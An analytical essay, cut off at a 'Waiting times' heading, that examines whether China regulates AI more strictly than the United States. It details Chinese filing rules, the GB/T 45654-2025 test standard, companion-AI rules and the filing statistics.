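# The argument that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States

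## The race objection and the reply to it

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, American politicians have proposed many measures to regulate artificial intelligence, including licences for the most powerful models, safety tests before release, labels on machine-made content and a new federal agency. Opponents often raise the race objection, which is that regulating AI in the United States would let China take the lead. One reply is that American rules would give China little advantage because China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States, through registration with the government, tests before release, labelling and censorship. Researchers have made this reply since at least 2023, and members of Congress and their witnesses have taken it up.

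The reply is an argument with several steps, and its proponents do not all use the same ones. Much of its appeal is that it sounds like a plain matter of fact.

### The objection

American technology companies were warning about China well before chatbots. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of such warnings. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post, describes similar warnings in the fights over privacy law and breaking up big technology firms.

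Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the race objection at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who wanted a new agency to oversee AI, asked him what risks the agency would bring. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first said that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and then that a small company might struggle with rules that OpenAI could handle. He still seemed to favour regulation. Shortly afterwards, Welch compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman called this "a great analogy". Two years later his emphasis had shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators that, to keep winning, the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

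In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a New York Times podcast interview, Douthat (2025) asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is a harder case than Altman's because a pause would delay American companies for as long as it lasted, while an agency might delay them only by some weeks of paperwork.

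The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, rejects the objection but sets out its logic fairly. The argument is that regulation stifles innovation and China is not stifling its own, so the United States would fall behind if it regulated alone. It also wouldn't get the safety it sought, because Chinese systems would cause the same harms.

This objection is stronger if even a small lead in AI matters a great deal. In an ordinary industry, a company that loses three months loses some sales. But Transformer describes how officials under President Biden came to think that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) might gain lasting dominance over everyone else. If they were right, even a short delay could decide who gains that dominance. A reader named Matt Reardon made this point in a comment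 on Sunstein's post. He argued that the real dispute is over rules strong enough to guard against human extinction, and that those rules directly affect the work where the winner might take all.

The strongest form of the objection concerns rules that would slow the most capable models, and has little to do with labels on synthetic video. Even people who are very worried about those models can hold it. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but warned in the same essay that not building the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

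Companies have also found the objection useful. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The argument serves the interests of the people making it, which is a reason to check it but does not show that it is wrong.

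The race objection still persuades American politicians. In May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). The order he signed two weeks later set up voluntary government testing of new models thirty days before their release, down from ninety in the earlier draft. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

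### The reply

Every version of the objection includes a claim about China itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, stated it outright in an interview that Navigating AI Risks quotes, saying, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." The reply disputes this claim, and readers need to know a little about how China governs the internet to follow it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet regulator and administers most of the country's AI rules. It answers to both the Communist Party and the government, and its older job is policing what people read and post online. No American agency has a comparable role. The CAC regulates AI mainly through required filings. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the CAC. This generative AI filing is separate from the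 earlier algorithm filing, which requires companies to give the CAC details of recommendation systems and other algorithms that can influence the public.

On paper, a filing is a lighter requirement than a licence, but in practice China's generative AI filing has worked much like a licence. Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve them.

With that in hand, the reply goes like this:

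1. China's rules on AI are stricter than those the United States has or is seriously considering.
2. Those rules burden Chinese developers, who spend time and money on meeting them and may end up with worse products.
3. Therefore American rules would cede little, since the rival already carries a load of its own.

The third step follows from the second only if American rules would be no more burdensome than Chinese ones and both affected the same part of AI development. For example, China might require every chatbot to be tested for political orthodoxy, while American law slowed the training of the most powerful models. The Chinese rules might well be stricter, but the American law could still cause the United States to lose its lead.

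Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argues that the American proposals under serious consideration would impose far lighter compliance burdens than China's rules do. He says many of them would only create ways to verify what companies already claim. This seems a good answer to someone who objects to thirty days of voluntary testing, but not to someone who objects to the pause that Douthat asked Vance about, because the Chinese rules contain nothing like a pause.

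The reply also doesn't address the belief that a small lead could be decisive. People who hold that belief would not be reassured to hear that little would be lost.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser (2026) give the most detailed recent statement of the reply in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They wrote it after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, an order the department later reversed. They argue that American policy rests on two fallacies. The first is that denying models and chips to rivals keeps the United States ahead. They call the second "Domestic Regulation Creates Drag".

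They concede that heavy-handed rules can freeze a young industry and protect its incumbents, and they cite Europe as a warning. But the picture of China racing unencumbered, they write, "does not survive contact with the factual record". They point to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, synthetic media from 2022 and generative AI from 2023. They also note that developers had filed more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025, and that the CAC can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. Graylin called the idea that China will win if America slows down "complete BS" when he spoke to James Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

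Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that when Washington allowed limited exports of the H200, an advanced American chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, in order to push demand towards Chinese chips. They conclude that a country racing at any cost would not refuse the better chip. This is a fair argument against the claim that China is racing at any cost. But a government can also compete by accepting weaker chips now so that it depends on nobody in five years. The episode is evidence about Chinese industrial policy, but it shows little about whether Chinese developers work under strict rules.

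Sunstein answers the race objection without relying on Chinese law, so his answer holds whatever the facts about China are. He asks what a given rule is for. Nobody thinks the United States should have delayed the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because the Act prevents harm to Americans whatever China does. He argues that much AI regulation could be similar, since rules against fraud or rules protecting property would be worth having for domestic reasons. His answer is weakest for the rules Reardon had in mind, which are meant only to restrain the most capable systems. Those are also the rules for which people most want the reply about Chinese law to be true.

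### What "stricter" means

The first step of the reply says that China's rules are stricter, and people use that word for at least three different things.

People who say China regulates AI more strictly may mean that it has more rules. Sheehan counts over half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and Congress has passed nothing similar. But the count depends heavily on how governments divide their rules among laws. China issues narrow regulations one at a time, an approach its officials call "small, fast, flexible", whereas the European Union put most of its requirements into a single AI Act. Europe would look almost unregulated if judged by its number of laws. The count also depends on whether it includes American state laws. Graylin and Rosenwasser list four AI laws from California alone.

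They may mean that Chinese developers have more work to do before release. The evidence on this point is more relevant, because the race objection is about time and this work takes time. Sheehan reports that a developer must test its model with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and that the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. The developer must also screen the training data. The American order of June 2026 contains nothing comparable, and the measures it does contain are voluntary.

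Or they may mean that China sets tighter limits on what models can do. This meaning matters most to anyone worried about frontier risk, which is severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. It is also the one people most easily assume from evidence about something else. According to Sheehan, the 2023 regulation was mainly meant to stop public chatbots from producing content that breaks China's controls on information. A model can answer questions about subversion of state power exactly as the rules require and still be very good at breaking into computers. So the thousands of test questions are good evidence of tight limits on speech, but almost no evidence of limits on dangerous abilities.

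A country could also restrict AI severely with few rules and no testing. A one-sentence law against training models above a certain size would add only one rule and require no testing, but it would restrict AI more severely than anything in force in either country. A labelling law also adds to the number of rules, but it doesn't change a model's abilities.

Graylin and Rosenwasser conflate two of these meanings. Their table comparing the United States, the European Union and China has a row for "Frontier model pre-release review". China's entry is "enforced", based on the security assessment and the filing. The American entry is "phasing in", which covers the voluntary cybersecurity review and state laws on frontier safety. These entries establish that China has a compulsory review before release and that the US federal government does not. A reader could easily conclude that China already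 requires by law what America is only beginning to try, but the two countries are largely reviewing models for different things.

The newest version of the reply comes from Madeline Carr (2026), who argues in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* that much of what American AI leaders now request, such as evaluation, filing and government oversight, already exists in China. She grants that the Chinese checks are "not identical" to the independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies, but thinks they serve some of the same purposes.

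For frontier risk, Carr relies on China's AI safety governance framework, whose third version came out in September 2026 and discusses chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and the loss of human control. But she also quotes a Carnegie analysis that describes the framework as a way to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions". That analysis dates from October 2025, so it must describe an earlier version. It is still a problem for the reply, because outside analysts saw the document she relies on for the greatest dangers as a way to avoid strict rules.

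### The 2023 and 2026 versions

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the best-known early reply to the race objection in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, they argued that the fear of regulation handing China the lead was overblown, because Chinese developers lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were two or three years behind the best American ones, perhaps more.

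Part of their explanation was that Chinese developers faced far stricter political and regulatory constraints than American developers did. Rules already in force required providers to "dispel rumors" that their products spread, and draft rules from April 2023 would also have made developers responsible for the truth of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, and the Tiananmen Square protests took place in 1989.

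Others held similar views at the time. Navigating AI Risks listed China's willingness to hold back its own technology companies among the reasons the United States could safely adopt guardrails. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* credits with overturning such preconceptions.

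Sheehan writes in a June 2026 article that for four years China had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world, and that it largely caught up during those years. He credits the catch-up not to regulation but to researchers, capital and computing power, which he thinks matter far more than policy. The same fundamentals, he adds, have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. The testing requirements slowed Chinese releases at first, and some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But regulators learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became more reasonable. He concludes that competition and regulation are compatible.

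Both articles argue that America can regulate AI without losing to China, but they rely on opposite assumptions about whether China's rules held it back. In the 2023 article, America could accept some slowdown because the rules were slowing China more. The 2026 article argues that the rules did not slow China much, so Americans need not expect much slowdown from regulation either.

The rules may have slowed China somewhat even though it caught up, but the two versions of the argument would still conflict, because they require delays of different lengths. If the rules delayed Chinese developers by a year, they were a real handicap, as the 2023 version requires, but Sheehan's example is a poor argument for regulation. If the delay was only a few weeks, his example is a good one, but Chinese rules do not protect an American lead.

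Toner, Xiao and Ding based their case on more than China's rules, which they said only "could prove a real impediment". They also pointed to China's dependence on American chips and its weak economy, and argued that America was far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious. This last argument doesn't depend on Chinese regulation, but it holds only as long as America keeps its lead.

Sheehan's version has a different weakness. It relies on a single case, and nobody knows whether China would have caught up sooner without the rules. The regulatory burden also changed over those four years. In its history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2022 to early 2025 the "Catch-Up Era", in which Beijing loosened restrictions to boost growth after a crackdown on technology companies. This can be consistent with Sheehan's account, since a government can add regulations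 while reducing its overall control of an industry. But if China gained on America while restrictions were easing, its record is weaker evidence that heavy regulation does no harm.

Graylin and Rosenwasser use both versions within a few paragraphs. They write that Beijing has shown review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry", which is Sheehan's point. They then tell people who wanted to wait for China to be cautious that "the reciprocity had already been there", treating the same review as a sacrifice China was making.

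## What the Chinese rules require

How much review before release burdens Chinese developers depends on what they must do and when. Most of their duties come from five regulations that the CAC issued jointly with other ministries and that took effect between 2022 and 2026. The largest fines come from an older statute, the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in 2025. A technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests and their pass marks.

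### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

The oldest of the five regulations took effect on 1 March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. It mainly concerns video feeds, search engines, shopping sites and delivery apps, but its definition of algorithmic recommendation also includes algorithms that generate content, according to the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

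Some of the requirements resemble rules in the European Union or California. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, sellers may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, and apps that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest. Others concern what people read, requiring providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and to give prominence on front pages and in trending searches to content that fits "mainstream value orientations".

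Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also file the algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. The same phrase (other translators write "public opinion attributes") determines who must file under the next two regulations, and none of the three defines it. The CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments for online services had already applied it to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people to act. On that reading, almost any chatbot open to everyone would qualify, while a tool that removes noise from recordings might not.

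The filing requirement depends on whether a service could influence public opinion, not on how capable the system is. A provider must therefore file for a mediocre chatbot with ten million users, but not for a far more capable model that only its own engineers can use.

On paper, the algorithm filing requirement is light. Within ten working days of starting the service, a provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish. Under the text, regulators can refuse the filing only if something is missing. Otherwise they must accept it and issue a number within thirty working days. If a provider doesn't file, regulators can issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000).

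The second regulation covers "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar technology. The government adopted it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines the term to include text generation and question-and-answer dialogue. So China had binding rules for chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release, although the drafters can't have been responding to it.

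These provisions apply to the companies that run such services, to the "technical supporters" that supply them and, in part, to users. Before launch, a provider needs a way to verify its users' real identities, for example through their phone numbers. It must also assess the security of any tool that edits faces or voices, or that generates scenes touching on national security or the country's image. It may do this itself or hire a professional body. The 2022 filing duty also applies.

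Once the service is running, the provider must review what users put in and what the system produces. It must also keep logs, report illegal content, correct false information and label anything that could mislead the public. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, so a company that skips these steps may lose its main route to customers even without an inspection. The provisions set no fines themselves and refer to other laws for penalties, which are heavier when the consequences are serious. Regulators who find a large security risk can also make a provider stop registering new users.

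### Generative AI services

Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures, China's main regulation on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other software can call. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

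Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) sets out the central duty in five parts. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They must also take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, avoid harming other people's rights or health, and make their services more transparent and accurate.

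Other articles require providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, and to get consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. Providers must also take "effective measures" to increase the truth and accuracy of their training data, a much milder requirement than the one in the April 2023 draft that Toner, Xiao and Ding cited. The final text also provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation and encourages work on chips, algorithms and shared data.

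After launch, the provider is legally responsible for the chatbot's answers as their producer, so it can't treat them as somebody else's speech. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating that content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, handle complaints, and guard against minors becoming addicted. Inspectors can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

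Article 17 requires any provider whose service has the public opinion properties described above to complete a security assessment and a filing. For the filing, it refers to the 2022 provisions, under which a company files after it launches. Companies now have to complete a separate generative AI filing before launch, which Article 17 doesn't spell out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, providers must register and pass a security assessment before release.

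The published articles therefore describe something closer to notification, but in practice the filing has become a licence. This gap makes it harder to compare the legal texts, and it allows regulators to tighten or relax the review without changing the law.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own either. Where another law provides a penalty, that law applies. Otherwise regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A provider with millions of users would probably fear suspension far more than any fine in the 2022 provisions.

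### Research and services outside the scope

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers a university laboratory, a bank that gives a model only to its own staff, and a Chinese company that sells a chatbot only abroad.

The Measures don't require a company to ask permission before a training run or to tell anyone about it, however much computing power it uses. They also don't require the company to test the finished model while keeping it in-house. If the model were extremely good at writing software, the company could use it to speed up its own research for a year without filing anything, as long as it didn't offer the model to the public.

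The Measures are less clear about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They regulate services, so they plainly cover a company that uses such a model to put a chatbot online in China, but they do not specifically address a company that only publishes the parameters.

Despite the exemption, the rules affect how developers train public chatbots, though through the contents of the data rather than limits on what the model can do. A company that intends to launch a chatbot will have to show where its training data came from and how it filtered them, and it can't easily reconstruct those records afterwards.

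A newer set of measures on ethics review may reach further into research. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), says they require organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review the work. Outside experts must also review some high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), 段, 王 and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun see the measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. The duty covers AI activities and not only public services, so a laboratory could have to conduct a review long before release. But review by a company's own committee is a much weaker restraint than requiring the company to obtain a licence before training a model.

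An American law requiring tests before a public launch would resemble, at least in form, what Chinese companies already face. These Chinese regulations do not require companies to get approval before a large training run.

### Labels

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, about six months after the government issued them. They apply to the providers that the three earlier regulations cover, to the platforms where people post content, and to the people who post it.

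AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of label. The first is visible or audible, such as a notice beside a chatbot's text, a spoken notice in an audio clip or a mark on the opening screen of a video. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the piece of content. A mandatory national standard sets the formats. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) gives examples, including the letters "AI" in text or superscript and a particular rhythm in sound.

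Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If the label is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-made, they add a notice that it might be synthetic. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected to be synthetic. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or offer tools for doing so.

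One large exception lets a provider leave the visible label off content if the user asks, as long as the service agreement explains the user's own duty to label and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. The hidden label is still compulsory. Penalties again come from other laws. A company must also submit material about its labelling when it files an algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment, so a labelling failure could delay a launch. Otherwise, labelling takes engineering work on the finished product and has little effect on how fast a company can train its next model.

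### The Cybersecurity Law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to "network operators", which include anyone who provides a service over a network, and so nearly every AI company with users. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the amendment was the first since the law was enacted in 2016, and it raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad.

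The amendment also added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state supports research into algorithms, builds computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens the monitoring of risks, according to CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article gives developers no new duty, so its addition does not mean that China now has a statute regulating AI.

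A network operator that discovers prohibited information from its users must stop it spreading, delete it, keep records and report it. If the operator fails to do so, or ignores an official order to remove such information, regulators can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The range rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. In exceptionally severe cases, the fine is 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to about $1.5 million), and regulators must also impose a further sanction, ranging from a suspension of business to the loss of the company's operating licence. Regulators can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan.

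It is unclear how well these penalties fit a chatbot. The duty to remove content concerns information that users publish, while a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model. An official order to stop transmission could apply to either. For a large technology company, 10 million yuan would be a small sum, so the power to close the service is the more serious threat.

### AI companions

The newest of the five regulations covers AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. Five departments issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) in China's official Science and Technology Daily.

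The draft's main uncertainty was its scope. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final version is fairly narrow. According to Latham & Watkins, it excludes customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research, as long as the service doesn't involve continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant that many people confide in could still be a borderline case.

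A company must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a companion service and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology changes the service significantly. The assessment must cover how the company handles training data, responds to users in crisis, and protects minors and the elderly.

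The duties after launch are unusually specific. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under eighteen, and children under fourteen need a guardian's consent for other companion services. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must send a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also may not keep people talking when they are trying to leave.

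The fines are small, usually 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct violations. They can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also shut the service down.

These rules are good evidence that Chinese AI regulation goes beyond censorship. The companion regulation repeats the usual list of banned political content, but its protections for children and people in distress address harms that worry parents and legislators in many countries. These protections don't concern frontier risk.

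### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It is only a "recommended" standard, as Zhang and colleagues note, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company that needs a filing has a strong reason to follow it. Some of the companies that have to pass its tests helped to draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

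The tests begin with the training data. In CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a developer must sample each source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. The developer must then filter everything it has collected and check the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

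Other data requirements look much harder to meet. A developer may not collect web pages whose owners have forbidden it through the usual technical signals. Anyone checking compliance samples 4,000 items, and each one that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. Few developers that train on large parts of the internet could show this for everyone named in their data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

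To test the model itself, the developer prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 kinds of harm under five headings, which correspond closely to the five parts of Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but in effect it tests whether a model complies with Article 4, which is binding.

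| Heading | Kinds of harm | What they include | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; terrorism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false information; other content that the law bans | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other grounds | 450 |
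| Commercial violations | 5 | Breaches of intellectual property, business ethics and trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, misuse of someone's likeness, defamation, breaches of privacy | 140 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

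The minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes.

Between three and six of the 31 harms are political, depending on how broadly one defines the term. Subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image plainly are. Terrorism, false information and "other" banned content could be, because officials can stretch them to cover criticism of the government. The rules guarantee only 150 of the 2,000 questions to the first three harms, or 300 to all six. Discrimination has the largest minimum number of questions of any heading.

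These counts somewhat understate the weight of politics in the tests. Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords and update it every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each harm under the socialist values heading and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. CSET (2025) concludes in its *Translation Snapshot* that these and related standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. That seems right about the motive, but developers still put a good part of the work into problems that American companies also test for.

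None of the 31 harms in the standard is specifically about loss of human control or help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent might fail under national security or one of the catch-all categories, but the standard doesn't require the developer to test for this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks.

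The main test requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to contain none of the 31 harms. Sheehan calls these answers "correct", but a refusal would normally pass too, since it contains nothing harmful. A developer could then get a perfect score with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything, but the standard prevents this with two further tests.

The developer must write at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled. This second set must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss the government in a way that regulators accept, which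 is probably more difficult than blocking every question that mentions it.

The pass marks alone don't show how strict the tests are. If the bank contains 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those 50. A model could give unacceptable answers to all 25 and still pass if it failed no more than 75 of the other questions. It could also pass the refusal test after answering every question on subversion, since there would be about 12 among the 300 sampled and the model may wrongly answer 15. It's hard to imagine the CAC approving such a model, so the real standard on the most sensitive subjects is surely higher than 90 percent.

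The tests could be easier than they look on less sensitive subjects, because the developer writes its own questions. A developer that wanted a good score on age discrimination could word its questions politely. But the standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside testers, who can use questions the developer has never seen.

### Launching a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a text chatbot in Chinese and English. If it follows the standard and uses the smallest samples allowed, it would go through roughly these steps.

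1. It trains the model without asking anyone's permission. But for each source of data it should have sampled the content first. If it looked at 1,000 pages from a forum and found 51 with illegal or unhealthy material, it had to leave the forum out.
2. It draws 4,000 texts at random from the filtered data, and its staff read them. No more than 160 may be unacceptable. Software checks a tenth of all the data, with a limit of two bad items in every hundred.
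3. It prepares the keyword library and the three sets of questions, at least 3,000 questions altogether, in both languages.
4. It puts 1,000 questions from the main bank to the model and has people judge the answers. The model may fail 100 of them, and with 101 failures it doesn't pass. The company then samples 1,000 questions for software to judge, and the model may fail another 100.
5. It samples 300 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model may answer 15. It samples 300 that the model should answer, of which the model may refuse 15.
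6. It builds the rest of the service, including identity checks, labels, a complaints channel and a filter on what users type. Users must be able to stop the company training on their conversations, and the standard suggests that this should take no more than four clicks.
7. It submits its security assessment and completes the generative AI filing, then waits for the regulators, which has taken some companies several months. It also makes the algorithm filing. App stores check its paperwork before they list the app.
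8. After launch it monitors the service, reports illegal content and keeps the keywords and questions up to date. When it makes an important change to the model, it assesses the model's safety again.

At these sample sizes, the company tests 2,600 answers, and the model may get up to 230 wrong. But the model must pass each test separately, so wrongly refusing 16 questions is enough to fail, even if every other answer is correct.

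If the company built its chatbot on a model that another firm had already filed, it would instead go through app registration, a lighter local procedure. If it gave the chatbot the personality of a devoted friend, it would also need the companion assessment before launch, and another when the service reached 100,000 monthly users.

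## The filing and enforcement record

If the Hangzhou company's filing succeeded, its chatbot would join a list that the CAC updates about every two months. These updates, local regulators' announcements and the record of punishments give some idea of how officials apply the rules. They matter to the reply because a strict rule that nobody enforces would not burden Chinese developers much.

### The number of filings

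The number of generative AI filings has grown faster each year. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports the CAC's counts up to July 2025, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the totals for the end of that year. For 2026, the February count is in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), the June count of 988 services is in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (Yicai, 2026), and the October count is in the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

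| Date | Services with a generative AI filing | Apps with a registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| July 2025 | over 490 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

On these figures, about 20 services a month completed the filing in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. App registrations have recently grown faster. There were 46 new registrations and 48 new filings in January and February 2026, compared with 224 and 133 in September and October. Most products now joining the lists therefore go through only the lighter local procedure.

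Besides China's rivals to ChatGPT, the list of filings includes services for medicine, finance, manufacturing and education, according to Cui. The filing requirement also applies to phone makers, including foreign ones. In July 2026, seven AI services that run on phones completed the filing, including those of Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

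The large number of successful filings, which Graylin and Rosenwasser cite as part of their case that China is not racing unencumbered, is at least as consistent with an easy review as with a demanding one. If 1,300 services had applied by October 2026, nearly all would have passed. If 5,000 had applied, three quarters would have failed, withdrawn or still be waiting. The CAC does not publish the number of applications, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

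The CAC also doesn't publish refusals or the number of companies that withdrew after officials asked for changes. Companies that never applied don't appear in its notices, though the rules may have affected them most. They may include the companies that Sheehan says gave up on generative AI.

The totals also seem to include services that have closed. Each new total in 2026 equals the previous total plus the latest filings, so a service that closed in 2024 would still count towards the 1,245.

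The growth is hard to interpret for the same reasons. More companies may be applying, officials may be reviewing them faster, or more kinds of product may now need a filing.

### Waiting times

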